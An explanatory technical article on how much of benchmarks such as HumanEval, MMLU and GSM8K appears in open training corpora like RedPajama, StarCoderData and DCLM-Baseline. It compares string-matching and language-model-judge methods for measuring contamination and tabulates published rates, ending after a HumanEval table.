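# How much of a benchmark appears in open training data: contamination rates for RedPajama, StarCoder data and similar corpora

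## Open training corpora, benchmarks, and what a contamination rate measures

A large language model gets its first and longest training on a pre-training corpus, a body of text and code that now often contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers then score the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, called items, usually with a reference answer for each. Most benchmarks are public, and most pre-training corpora come from the public web and public code repositories, so benchmark items get into training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the share of a benchmark's items they find in a corpus is the contamination rate. For one benchmark and one corpus, published rates can range from zero to more than a tenth. Much of that spread arises because researchers disagree about how closely a training text must resemble a benchmark item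 to count.

Contamination matters because a benchmark score is meant to indicate how well a model handles problems it has not seen. If a benchmark of 164 Python exercises was in the training data along with the solutions, a correct answer may reflect skill or recall. The score alone can't separate the two, and there is no standard correction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared a training run on data with leaked benchmark items against a matched run on cleaned data. The model trained on the leaked data scored substantially higher on DROP, a reading test, but lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that had leaked in full.

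Researchers need access to a corpus to search it for benchmark items, and they usually can't get it. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder released their models' weights but not the training data, so outsiders can't tell how far benchmarks had leaked into it. For models like these, researchers have to infer contamination from the models' behaviour. Direct searches are possible only for the few corpora that have been published in full, and studies of contamination rates repeatedly use the same ones.

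### The corpora

Almost every text corpus starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that crawls the web and publishes snapshots, also called dumps. Each snapshot's label gives the year and week, so 2023-06 is from early 2023. A snapshot is mostly spam, boilerplate and repetition, and corpora differ mainly in how their makers filter it and what they add.

RedPajama-Data-1T, or RedPajama-V1, was the most common stand-in for closed data in contamination studies of its generation. Together AI and its partners built it in 2023 as an open copy of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA language models, using published descriptions of about a paragraph per source. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.2 trillion tokens from seven sources. Five Common Crawl snapshots supply 878 billion of them, and C4, an older filtered web corpus, supplies 175 billion. The rest comes from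 GitHub code (59 billion), arXiv scientific papers (28 billion), books (26 billion), Wikipedia (24 billion) and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange (20 billion). The GitHub portion matters most for programming benchmarks, though it makes up only about 5% of the corpus. The GitHub filters check file length, the share of alphanumeric characters and the file extension, so they would not catch a benchmark item.

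Even the size of such a corpus depends on who measures it. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) audited ten corpora with the same tools and measured RedPajama at 5.6 terabytes, 930 million documents and 1.02 trillion tokens. Their token count is lower than the official one, presumably because they split text into words by a general Unicode rule rather than with a language model's tokenizer. Weber and colleagues list the same corpus at 3.0 terabytes, probably a compressed size. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues also found that about half of RedPajama's documents are exact duplicates.

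The contents have changed too. The longest document in the audited copy of RedPajama was a 28-million-token encyclopedia from Books3, a collection of books that the makers have since withdrawn over copyright. The Pile, an earlier mixed corpus released by the research group EleutherAI in 2020, has also lost sections for copyright reasons. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) cites these removals as an obstacle to direct comparison with older work. They also make contamination rates harder to compare, since two searches of "the Pile" some years apart may have covered different text.

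The main open corpus of code is The Stack, first published in 2022 by BigCode, an open research project run by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. It holds 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed GitHub code in more than 350 programming languages. In 2023 BigCode filtered it to make StarCoderData, which it used to train a model called StarCoder. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe in *StarCoder* how they kept 86 languages, removed near-duplicate files, and had eighteen volunteers look through samples of each file type for anything that did not look like code written by people. Some languages shrank a great deal, with HTML going from 147 gigabytes to 29. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained on part of StarCoderData, gives the size of the full set as 783 gigabytes of code plus 99 gigabytes of GitHub issues, notebooks and commit records.

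Two newer corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 Mix, are several times larger. DCLM-Baseline, from 2024, contains only web text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its makers filtered and deduplicated a large pool of Common Crawl pages, scored each page with a small text classifier, and kept the top 10%. Dolma 3 Mix is the pre-training corpus of Olmo 3, the 2025 model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). About 76% of its tokens come from Common Crawl pages up to the end of 2024 and nearly 14% from academic PDFs. Most of the remainder is code and mathematical web pages. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the web pages they rated best up to seven times each. They removed benchmark items mainly from the smaller datasets used in later stages of training, citing evidence that models memorise most near the end, so the pre-training mix may still contain benchmark items.

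| Corpus | Year | Size | Documents | Tokens | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 1.4 TB | 211 million | 286 billion | Elazar and colleagues |
| The Stack | 2022 | 7.8 TB | 545 million | 1.5 trillion | Elazar and colleagues |
| RedPajama-V1 | 2023 | 5.6 TB | 930 million | 1.02 trillion | Elazar and colleagues |
| StarCoderData | 2023 | 0.9 TB | – | 250 billion | *EngGPT2* |
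| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 21.3 TB | 2.95 billion | 3.71 trillion | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 2025 | – | 3.87 billion | 5.93 trillion | Ettinger and colleagues |

These corpora share sources, so they are not independent samples of the internet. The DCLM-Baseline figures come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Ai2 model trained on that corpus and 83 billion tokens of filtered StarCoder code. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 Mix come from RedPajama by way of another dataset. A benchmark item found in two of these corpora may well come from the same file.

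### The benchmarks

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 handwritten Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a docstring (a plain-English description of what the function should do), and the model has to write the body. Hidden tests then run the code. Every problem also has a reference solution, so a corpus search has to look for both the docstring and the solution, because a corpus may contain one without the other. Google published MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) the same year, with 500 problems in its test set. Its tasks are shorter, often a single sentence with a few example tests, and many are exercises that any programming course might set.

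MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 four-option test questions across 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all word problems in school arithmetic. CodeForces is a website that runs programming contests, and researchers use its problems as benchmark items because they are hard and have a date. Contestants' solutions circulate widely, including on GitHub.

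The size of a benchmark limits the precision of its contamination rate. A single disputed match changes the rate by about 0.6 percentage points on HumanEval, but by only 0.007 percentage points on MMLU, which has far more questions.

### Cleaning StarCoderData

Before outside researchers searched StarCoderData, Li and colleagues had decontaminated it by removing files that matched benchmark items. They deleted every file that contained a docstring or solution from HumanEval or MBPP, a docstring from APPS (a larger set of coding problems), a question from GSM8K, or a prompt from DS-1000 (a thousand data-science tasks). Python had the most matches, with 558 files removed, or roughly 0.004% of the about 13 million Python files in the deduplicated Stack.

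By this rule, the finished corpus has no contamination from these benchmarks. But the rule relies on string matching, which looks for identical runs of characters. If someone indents a HumanEval solution with tabs where the original has four spaces, a strict comparison finds no match, even though the program is the same. Lozhkov and colleagues fixed this for StarCoder 2, the successor model, by ignoring whitespace when they compared files with benchmark items, though a solution with renamed variables would still get through. They also exempted four kinds of source from the check: software documentation, arXiv papers, Wikipedia, and a bundle of small maths and coding datasets. Any later study that reports a rate above zero for StarCoderData is therefore mostly measuring what a stricter or looser definition of a match finds after the first filter has removed its own matches.

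### Item rate and document rate

Two quite different fractions go by the name of contamination rate. The item rate is the share of the benchmark for which a search finds something in the corpus:

$$\text{item rate} = \frac{\text{benchmark items with at least one match in the corpus}}{\text{all items in the benchmark}}$$

The document rate is the share of the corpus that matches anything in the benchmark:

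$$\text{document rate} = \frac{\text{documents that match at least one benchmark item}}{\text{all documents in the corpus}}$$

The item rate and the document rate depend on the same matching rule but are otherwise largely unrelated. If one page in a corpus of a billion web pages lists all 164 HumanEval problems with their solutions, the item rate is 100% and the document rate is 0.0000001%. If that page is replaced with ten million pages that each contain the same single problem, the document rate rises to 1% and the item rate falls to 0.6%.

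The two rates also respond differently to the size of the corpus. Adding a billion pages of recipes and football reports leaves the item rate unchanged and halves the document rate in the example. Under a fixed matching rule, the item rate can never fall as a corpus grows, because new text can only add matches. Duplicates can change the document rate but not the item rate, which counts each item once however often it occurs. If half the documents in RedPajama are copies, the document rate depends on whether the copied pages contain benchmark items. For a question about a benchmark score, the item rate is the relevant fraction, since the score is itself a share of items. The document rate is mostly useful for estimating how much data decontamination would remove.

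The share of documents in a corpus that contain benchmark items can be very different from the share of benchmark items that appear in the corpus, and it can be hard to work out one from the other. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new way of filtering Common Crawl, is an example. The researchers searched about 62 million of their documents, some 60 billion tokens, for items from nine benchmarks and found matches in 243 documents. That document rate, 0.0004%, is negligible relative to the size of the corpus, as they say. But they also count 517 "contaminated evaluation instances" in those 243 documents. Of these instances, 322 are from MMLU and appear in 117 documents, which gives MMLU a document rate of about 0.0002%.

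If the 322 instances are all different test questions, the item rate is 322 out of 14,042, or 2.3%, which is some twelve thousand times the document rate. *FLUX* does not establish that they are all different, because it describes the documents in its table as unique but does not say the same of the instances.

The 322 instances may not be 322 separate test questions, because of how the search tool stores benchmarks. Gowtham and colleagues used decon, which Ai2 wrote for Olmo 3 and which looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that a document shares with a benchmark. According to its documentation, *Evaluation Dataset Management*, decon stores a multiple-choice question once with each possible answer, including the wrong ones. Its standard index holds 63,432 entries for MMLU, exactly four times the 15,858 questions in MMLU's test set, validation set and worked examples combined.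 A web page that reproduces one question with all its options could produce up to four hits. If the 322 instances are entries of this kind, they could come from as few as 81 questions, which would make the item rate about 0.6%. Some of those questions might also come from outside the test set.

The number of distinct questions could be even lower. Ai2's *Contamination Detection* shows a sample run of the same tool, decon, with 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents. Each match there appears to pair one document with one benchmark entry, so a popular question on fifty websites would count at least fifty times. But decon also keeps a separate number for each original question, and Gowtham and colleagues may have counted by that, in which case 322 would be close to the number of distinct questions. Their figures show only that the item rate for MMLU is at most 2.3%, and give no useful lower limit.

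One of the two quality filters they used to choose pages favours those that resemble the training questions of the same nine benchmarks in meaning rather than wording. A search for shared n-grams will find copies of test questions among those pages but miss most of the paraphrases. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether paraphrases count as contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), for instance, reports widespread semantic duplicates of benchmark items in the Olmo 3 training data, meaning texts that pose or solve the same problem in different words or code, despite the Olmo team's efforts to filter out duplicates.

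Researchers have defined contamination in three ways. Under the first definition, a benchmark item is contaminated when the corpus contains a copy of its text, or of a long enough stretch of it. Under the second, it is contaminated when the corpus contains the same problem in any wording, usually as judged by another language model. Under the third, either kind of overlap counts only if it raises a model's score, so the figure to report is an estimated performance gain, calculated as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that the search marked clean.

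## Counting only copied text

Researchers who count only copied text as contamination use string matching, for good reasons. Once the matching rule is fixed, the search involves no model and no judgement, so two teams with the same corpus and benchmark file should get the same list of matches whenever they run it. String matching is also fast enough to search all of a corpus with trillions of tokens, while slower methods have to work from a sample or a shortlist. Each match is a passage in a particular document, which anyone with access to the corpus can read.

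Researchers could read the matches, which is how they learned that many were harmless. Readable matches also let people pool evidence. The organisers of CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database to which anyone can submit cases through GitHub, and *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) draws on 566 reported entries.

### How much text has to match

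OpenAI's reports on its early GPT models introduced most of the rules still used to count copied text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI reported for GPT-2 in 2019 the percentage of a test set's 8-grams that also occurred in the training data. This percentage covers the whole test set and doesn't identify which items leaked.

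A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) classified each item separately in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the report on GPT-3. They called an item dirty if it shared even one n-gram with any training document, ignoring case and punctuation. For most benchmarks, n was 13 words. For benchmarks with short items, they lowered n to a length that about 95% of the items reach, but never below 8, except for artificial word puzzles.

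"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, flagged more than 50% of the items in a quarter of its benchmarks as overlapping with the training data, and more than 90% in three reading tests (QuAC, SQuAD and DROP). In every case inspected from those three tests, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers, usually because the benchmark's makers had taken the passage from the web. A quarter of the items in a German–English translation test were also flagged, but the matches were mostly snippets of news in one language, without the translation. In the Winograd benchmark, however, 132 of the 273 pronoun puzzles were in the training data, in a different format. The same rule gave mostly false alarms on one benchmark and mostly real copies on another, and telling them apart required reading the matches.

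OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) switched from matching words to matching characters. The team removed spaces and symbols from every text, picked three random 50-character substrings from each item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of the three occurred in the training data. Removing spaces prevents differences in tabs and indentation from affecting matches in code. The random choice makes the check less reproducible, since a second run can pick different substrings and classify a partly copied item differently. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can err in both directions, because a small change to the text can hide a copy and a match on the question without the answer may mean little.

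In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team returned to n-grams but measured a proportion instead of looking for a single match. The proportion was the share of an item's tokens that lie inside some 8-gram found in the corpus, and the team set a separate threshold for each benchmark. On some benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, so many items had high overlap that even a raised threshold did not allow a useful comparison between clean and contaminated items.

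These rules can give different results for the same web page. A forty-word question contains 28 overlapping 13-grams. If a page reproduces the question with one word changed near the middle, 15 of them still match. Under the GPT-3 rule the item is dirty, because one match is enough. If the rule required 80% of the 13-grams to match, the item would count as clean, because only 54% do. Under the Llama 3 measure it scores about 98%, because 39 of the 40 words are still in an unchanged run of eight. If the page changes three words, one in every thirteen, the item is clean under the GPT-3 rule because no 13-gram matches.

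Matches for short items break even more easily. A fifteen-word programming task has only three 13-grams, and changing any of its eleven middle words alters all three.

### Every input in one document

Elazar and colleagues used a different rule in their audit of open corpora, which produced the best-known figures for RedPajama. They took 82 benchmarks from PromptSource, a library that stores each benchmark's items in separate labelled fields, and checked whether any single document contained all of a test item's input fields word for word. The fields could appear in any order, with any text between them. They did not look for the answer because answers take too many forms. For example, one copy of a benchmark may give a label as "entailment" and another as 0.

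Elazar and colleagues also kept only benchmarks with at least two input fields. One sentence from a film review can easily appear somewhere by chance, but two particular sentences are much less likely to appear in the same document unless it has some connection with the benchmark. They call the resulting rate an upper bound on exact copying, since a document can contain both fields without presenting them as a test item.

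For 67 of the 82 benchmarks, the contamination rate was below 5% in all four corpora searched. The other 15 include several near-duplicates, such as the same dataset listed under two names. For some of these 15, the rate differs greatly between corpora.

| Benchmark | Task | C4 | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | choose the likelier cause or effect | 0.60% | 1.20% | 100.00% |
| RTE (part of GLUE) | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.20% | 0.13% | 67.47% |
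| WiC | decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 64.43% | 18.57% | 60.21% |
| Winograd | work out what a pronoun refers to | 29.30% | 32.23% | 58.24% |
| SICK | judge how two sentences relate | 0.31% | 4.79% | 52.61% |
| LIAR | rate the truth of a political statement | 29.23% | 10.91% | 45.05% |
| AESLC | write the subject line of an email | 1.57% | 45.49% | 0.10% |

Elazar and colleagues don't explain these gaps, but the makeup of the corpora suggests a reason for some of them. AESLC consists of emails from the energy company Enron. The Pile also includes a collection of Enron emails, while RedPajama has no email source. So the 45.49% probably comes from the original emails, not from copies of the benchmark. Training on the Pile would still expose a model to the subject lines.

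RTE's test set has 3,000 sentence pairs, so the rates correspond to four pairs in the Pile and about 2,024 in RedPajama. A jump that large suggests that one or more data files were copied whole, as does COPA's 100% rate. Under this rule, one file containing a complete test set is enough to raise a benchmark's rate from near zero to 100%. LIAR's statements come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so its rate probably depends on how many of that site's pages each crawl fetched.

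The table also shows higher item rates in C4 than in RedPajama for WiC and AESLC. This should not happen, because RedPajama includes C4 and, under a fixed rule, adding text to a corpus can't lower the item rate. Perhaps the two copies of C4 differ, or the search engine handled them differently. Gaps of sixty points are too large to arise this way, but a four-point gap in this table means little.

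### Making terabytes searchable

A contamination search needs many thousands of lookups, and reading the whole corpus for each one would be impractical, so researchers search an index instead. Elazar and colleagues used a commercial search engine whose index takes up about twice as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by using an FM-index, a structure biologists use to search genomes.

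Given the word "banana", for example, the method lists every ending, sorts the endings alphabetically, and records the letter that comes before each one.

| Ending | Letter before it |
|---|---|
| a | n |
| ana | n |
| anana | b |
| banana | (start of word) |
| na | a |
| nana | a |

The search counts occurrences of "ana" by working backwards from its last letter. Three endings begin with "a", and they are adjacent because the list is sorted. Two of them have an "n" before them, so "na" occurs twice. Both endings that begin with "na" have an "a" before them, so "ana" also occurs twice. Each step matches one more letter, so the number of steps depends on the length of the search string and not on the length of the text.

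The index saves space by storing the right-hand column instead of the original text. That column, a mark for the end of the text and a count of each letter are enough to search the text and rebuild it. The column also compresses well because the same letters tend to come before the same endings (in English, the letter before "he " is very often "t"). To locate a match in the corpus, the index stores the position of only every 32nd ending and calculates the others when needed.

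Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes this way, including the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, in about 50 days on one large server. Counting how often a 50-character string appears takes about 0.4 seconds in the Pile and 1.7 seconds in DCLM-baseline. Once the index is built, anyone can use it to check a new benchmark without rescanning the text.

### Dirty rates in DCLM-baseline

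For each benchmark item, Xu and colleagues took every 50-character substring that begins at the start of a word, and computed the share that the corpus contains at least once:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{50-character substrings of the item that occur in the corpus}}{\text{all 50-character substrings taken from the item}}$$

An item is clean if its score is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or higher. These cut-offs come from Meta's report on Llama 2. Only dirty items count toward the published contamination rate. The search covers the question, or the passage for reading tests, but never the answer. For large benchmarks, the test used a sample of 1,000 items.

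The 80% cut-off is strict. A forty-word question has about 240 characters and yields roughly 32 substrings. Changing one word in the middle stops about nine of them from matching, which lowers the score to around 72% and moves the item from dirty to suspicious. The search is also sensitive to case and spacing. Nearly all the dirty items should therefore be close copies, at least of the question.

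Even so, the rates for DCLM-baseline are high for several of the most widely used benchmarks. The table also shows the share of suspicious items, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Benchmark | Dirty, the Pile | Dirty, DCLM-baseline | Suspicious, DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.5% | 32.3% | 0.5% |
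| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| CoQA (reading) | 8.0% | 18.4% | 37.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.7% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| MBPP | 0.0% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rates in DCLM-baseline to its size and to the decade of crawls it was selected from. The rates for the two ARC sets may have a more specific cause. About a third of each set is dirty and almost nothing is suspicious, so nearly every question appears either in full or not at all. Complete exam papers hosted on one or a few sites would explain this pattern better than scattered quotations would.

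The reported figures vary by one or two points, which doesn't affect the general picture. For ARC-Challenge, the main table gives 32.6% dirty items, while the appendix gives 341 out of 1,000, or 34.1%. The team's public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which repeats the search on new crawls and accepts benchmarks from anyone, lists 34.1% for ARC-Challenge and 28.4% for MMLU.

The cut-off matters much more for some benchmarks. MBPP is 0.4% dirty, but another 64 of its 500 problems are suspicious, and counting them would raise the rate to 13.2%. HellaSwag's rate would rise from zero to 34%. Many HellaSwag items open with text from the how-to site WikiHow, so partial matches are expected and may come from WikiHow pages rather than the benchmark. The MBPP matches are harder to interpret because MBPP's one-sentence tasks use stock phrases, and a 50-character substring can cover most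 of such a sentence.

The near-zero rates for code are weaker evidence of low contamination than they appear. DCLM-baseline contains web pages, not GitHub files, and Xu and colleagues searched it only for problem statements, not solutions. Some rates are also zero because the corpus predates the benchmark. The Pile came out in 2020, before HumanEval and MBPP existed, and LiveCodeBench collects contest problems from 2023 onwards, after the newest pages in DCLM-baseline. HumanEval's zero in DCLM-baseline is more informative, because the benchmark had been public for over a year by the corpus's 2022 cut-off. It shows that close copies of the prompts are rare or absent in that web text, but not whether RedPajama's code or StarCoderData contains them.

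### What the dirty items turned out to be

Xu and colleagues also checked how many matches were real. For each dirty item, they retrieved about 850 characters around its rarest matching substring and asked GPT-4o mini to sort the match into one of four types.

| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Early-2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and correct answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
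| Question, with the answer worded differently | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (false positive) | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%. False positives came from very short questions. For example, a common-sense test asks where you buy vegetables, and the same sentence appeared in unrelated dialogue. In the third row, the text contains the question, but a model could not have memorised the answer from it. Most of the GSM8K matches in the early-2025 crawl are of this kind. They come from a dataset that reproduces the questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models notice the errors.

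String matching did much better here than in the GPT-3 team's experience with reading tests, probably in large part because the cut-off is demanding. One shared 13-gram is weak evidence, while 80% of a question is strong evidence. The top row may be too high, however. SQuAD and CoQA supply 493 of the 1,737 dirty items in DCLM-baseline, or 28%, and for both the search covered only the passage. If none of those matches included the question, the top row could not exceed 72%, but it is 82.6%. Either the web pages reproduce questions along with the passages, or the language model accepted a passage containing the answer as a match for both question and answer. That mistake would be easy to make in SQuAD, where every answer is a phrase from the passage. The breakdown pools all the benchmarks, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

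### Scanning a corpus while building it

Xu and colleagues index the corpus and search it for benchmark text. Developers cleaning their own training data usually index the benchmarks instead, which are small, and scan the corpus once for matches. The decon tool that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3 uses this method. It samples n-grams at regular intervals from each document and looks more closely only when one of them occurs in a benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, it compares the full text of the answers, since a match on the letter A or B wouldn't show that the question had been copied.

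A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence adapted decon for one of the largest published scans, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models. The team raised the n-gram length for questions from 5 tokens to 8. When the tool finds a shared 8-gram, it extends the match token by token in both directions and then scores it. Rare n-grams add more to the score than common ones, short items must match more closely than long ones, and a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. The team removed every document that scored at least 0.85 out of 1.

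The team scanned all the training data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. The highest share of documents with a match in any dataset was 0.026%, in a set of instruction-style reasoning data, and 35 of the 37 datasets with any match were at or below 0.01%. It is unclear whether these rates cover all 208 benchmarks or only the 18. The published removals total 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, excluding two datasets that the team had not finished cleaning. About 172,000 of these matches are near-exact copies, with scores of 0.95 or higher.

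These are all document rates, and the report gives no item rates, but its counts of matches and documents show that benchmarks leak in different ways. MMLU accounts for 117,227 of the matches, several times its number of questions, so some of its questions must occur in many documents. The 5,218 matches for GSM8K come from 966 documents, more than five per document, which suggests copied lists of problems. The 3,826 matches for CodeForces come from 3,730 documents, about one per document, which fits people posting contest problems one at a time.

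A string search can also produce a higher rate where there is less reason to suspect copying. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a collection of private source code that companies contributed under contract and had never published. Before training a small model on part of it, Savenkov removed every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with any solution in several versions of HumanEval and MBPP, including translations into other programming languages. This removed 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%), a rate over eight times the highest in the K2-Horizon data.

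Very few of those files are likely to contain copied benchmark solutions. All the matches come from ten benchmark tasks, and 380 of the 907 files matched a single one, the PHP version of an MBPP problem about splitting a list, whose solution is a generic idiom. Thirteen tokens is a fairly long match in English prose, but in code, where brackets, commas and operators often count as tokens, it can be a line or two that thousands of programmers have written independently. Savenkov says that most of the removals are near-matches of this sort and accepts them, preferring to lose some files with no copied solution than to keep one that has it. This is sensible for cleaning a corpus, since 907 files are a small loss, but the 0.22% figure would be misleading as a measurement of contamination.

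When Brown and colleagues removed overlapping text from GPT-3's training data, they ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, because most of those were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. A limit like that would probably have spared the 380 PHP files. But it would also exempt a benchmark problem copied into eleven repositories, and the most widely copied problems are the ones a model is most likely to memorise. The K2-Horizon scoring is a compromise that gives common n-grams less weight instead of ignoring them, though no rule based only on frequency can distinguish a common idiom from a widely copied benchmark problem.

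### Reworded items

The main objection to string matching is that it finds only copied text. Translating a question into French, changing the names and numbers in a word problem, or renaming the variables in a program leaves few long stretches of text unchanged, but a model may learn as much from the altered version as from the original.

Researchers who use string matching acknowledge this. Elazar and colleagues write that their search misses text with small changes in wording, which a model could still exploit, and they cite earlier work in which near-copies of Winograd sentences in training data inflated benchmark results. Xu and colleagues list case-sensitive exact matching among the limitations of their analysis and say that paraphrased answers could also inflate scores. *K2-Horizon* states that the scan will not find a paraphrased or translated item.

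Their best reply is that a count of copies is still useful because it gives a minimum. If 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions appear nearly word for word in DCLM-baseline, including paraphrases can only raise the number of questions a model may have been trained on in some form. A sceptic can also check the figure by reading the matches, without having to agree on what makes two problems "the same". This argument works best when the matching rule is strict. A loose rule, such as a single shared 13-gram, produces false matches as well as missing real ones, so its rate can't be treated as a minimum.

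The reply is weaker when the rate is low. A corpus with a rate of zero for HumanEval or GSM8K could still be full of reworded versions, which are becoming more common as developers train on text written by other models. About 10 trillion tokens of the text prepared for pre-training the K2-Horizon models are synthetic, and the team names synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way items can get into a corpus. A model that rewrites a problem will usually change enough words that 8-gram matching misses it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes that string matching misses paraphrases, translations and other derived samples, so Nvidia's developers had a language model compare suspected training texts with the benchmark questions.

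## Counting reworded and equivalent items with a language-model judge

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reworded version of a GSM8K question about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, and the model has to work out what she earns. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and she "consumes" three. The arithmetic and the answer are the same, but a search for shared 10-grams finds no match between the two versions.

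Researchers who count semantic duplicates treat a reworded test item the same as a copy, because a model trained on it has still seen the problem. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on reworded test items, the models' scores on the original items rose steeply.

Developers' existing filters are another reason to count reworded items as well as copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked up the decontamination methods in nine reports on well-known models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. All the methods named in the reports are forms of string matching, except for a semantic filter that the Gemini 2.5 report mentions without giving details. If developers remove copies but leave rewordings in, a later count of copies mostly measures how well the filter worked.

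Training data can also contain reworded benchmark items when nobody used the benchmark to create it. Yang and colleagues found matches for 21 of the 164 HumanEval items (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote for fine-tuning.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) takes the argument furthest by counting solution fragments, forum discussions and synthetic data as contamination if they are close enough in meaning to a benchmark item to point a model towards the answer. Contamination in this sense is hard to count, because almost any useful textbook points towards some answers, though it may well be the right thing to worry about. The published rates are based on the narrower question of whether a training text and a benchmark item pose the same problem.

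### Embedding search, then a judge

A language model can judge whether two texts are reworded or equivalent versions of the same item, but checking every pair this way is impractical, since even 164 HumanEval items and half a million code files make 82 million pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore first run a search that takes little compute to find likely matches, then use the language model to check only those.

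The search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a benchmark item $t$ and a training text $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(t, c) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_c}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_c \rVert}$$

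A cosine of 1 means that the two texts' vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. For each benchmark item, the search keeps the $k$ training texts with the highest cosine, where $k$ is the search depth.

The judge, a strong language model, then compares the item with each of its $k$ candidates and outputs true or false. An item counts towards the item rate if the judge outputs true for at least one candidate. With $k = 1$, checking HumanEval takes 164 calls to the judge instead of 82 million.

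Some developers skip the judge and count every text above a similarity threshold, which takes even less computation, but no single threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that MMLU's abstract algebra questions all resemble each other, so a threshold of 0.4 flags many unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.8 suits algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to find.

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared 16 open collections of maths problems, all made for post-training (the stages after pre-training), with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled a sample of the candidate pairs without seeing any similarity scores. A rule that removed every problem with a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more to a benchmark item threw out 59 of 80 sampled training problems, but 52 of those 59 were different problems from the benchmark items they had matched. On collections set aside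 for testing, a stricter cut-off of 0.95 raised precision (the share of flagged pairs that really match) to 82% but lowered recall (the share of real matches that the rule flags) to 63%.

A rule that used a language-model judge for the doubtful pairs reached 98% precision and 98% recall. Exact matching produced no false matches but found only 7% of the confirmed ones. These recall figures cover only pairs that the search had already retrieved, so duplicates that the embedding model missed do not lower any rule's score.

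The judge can change a published rate by a factor of ten or more. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) gives HumanEval rates for several post-training datasets with and without a judge. In one dataset, the judge cut the share of items flagged by embedding similarity from 58.5% to 12.8%, and in another from 71.3% to 3.0%. String matching flagged no items in either dataset.

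When the search keeps only the top $k$ matches, adding text to a corpus can lower the item rate, because a similar passage that isn't a duplicate can have a slightly higher cosine than a real duplicate and displace it. This cannot happen in an exhaustive search.

### HumanEval in RedPajama, StarCoderData and The Stack

Yang and colleagues used this method on samples from three open code corpora, and their results are the most widely quoted contamination rates for RedPajama and StarCoderData.

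| Corpus | Sample searched | Texts in the sample | HumanEval items matched | Item rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V1, GitHub part | 16 GB | 1,625,000 | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| StarCoderData | 2.4 GB | 500,000 | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
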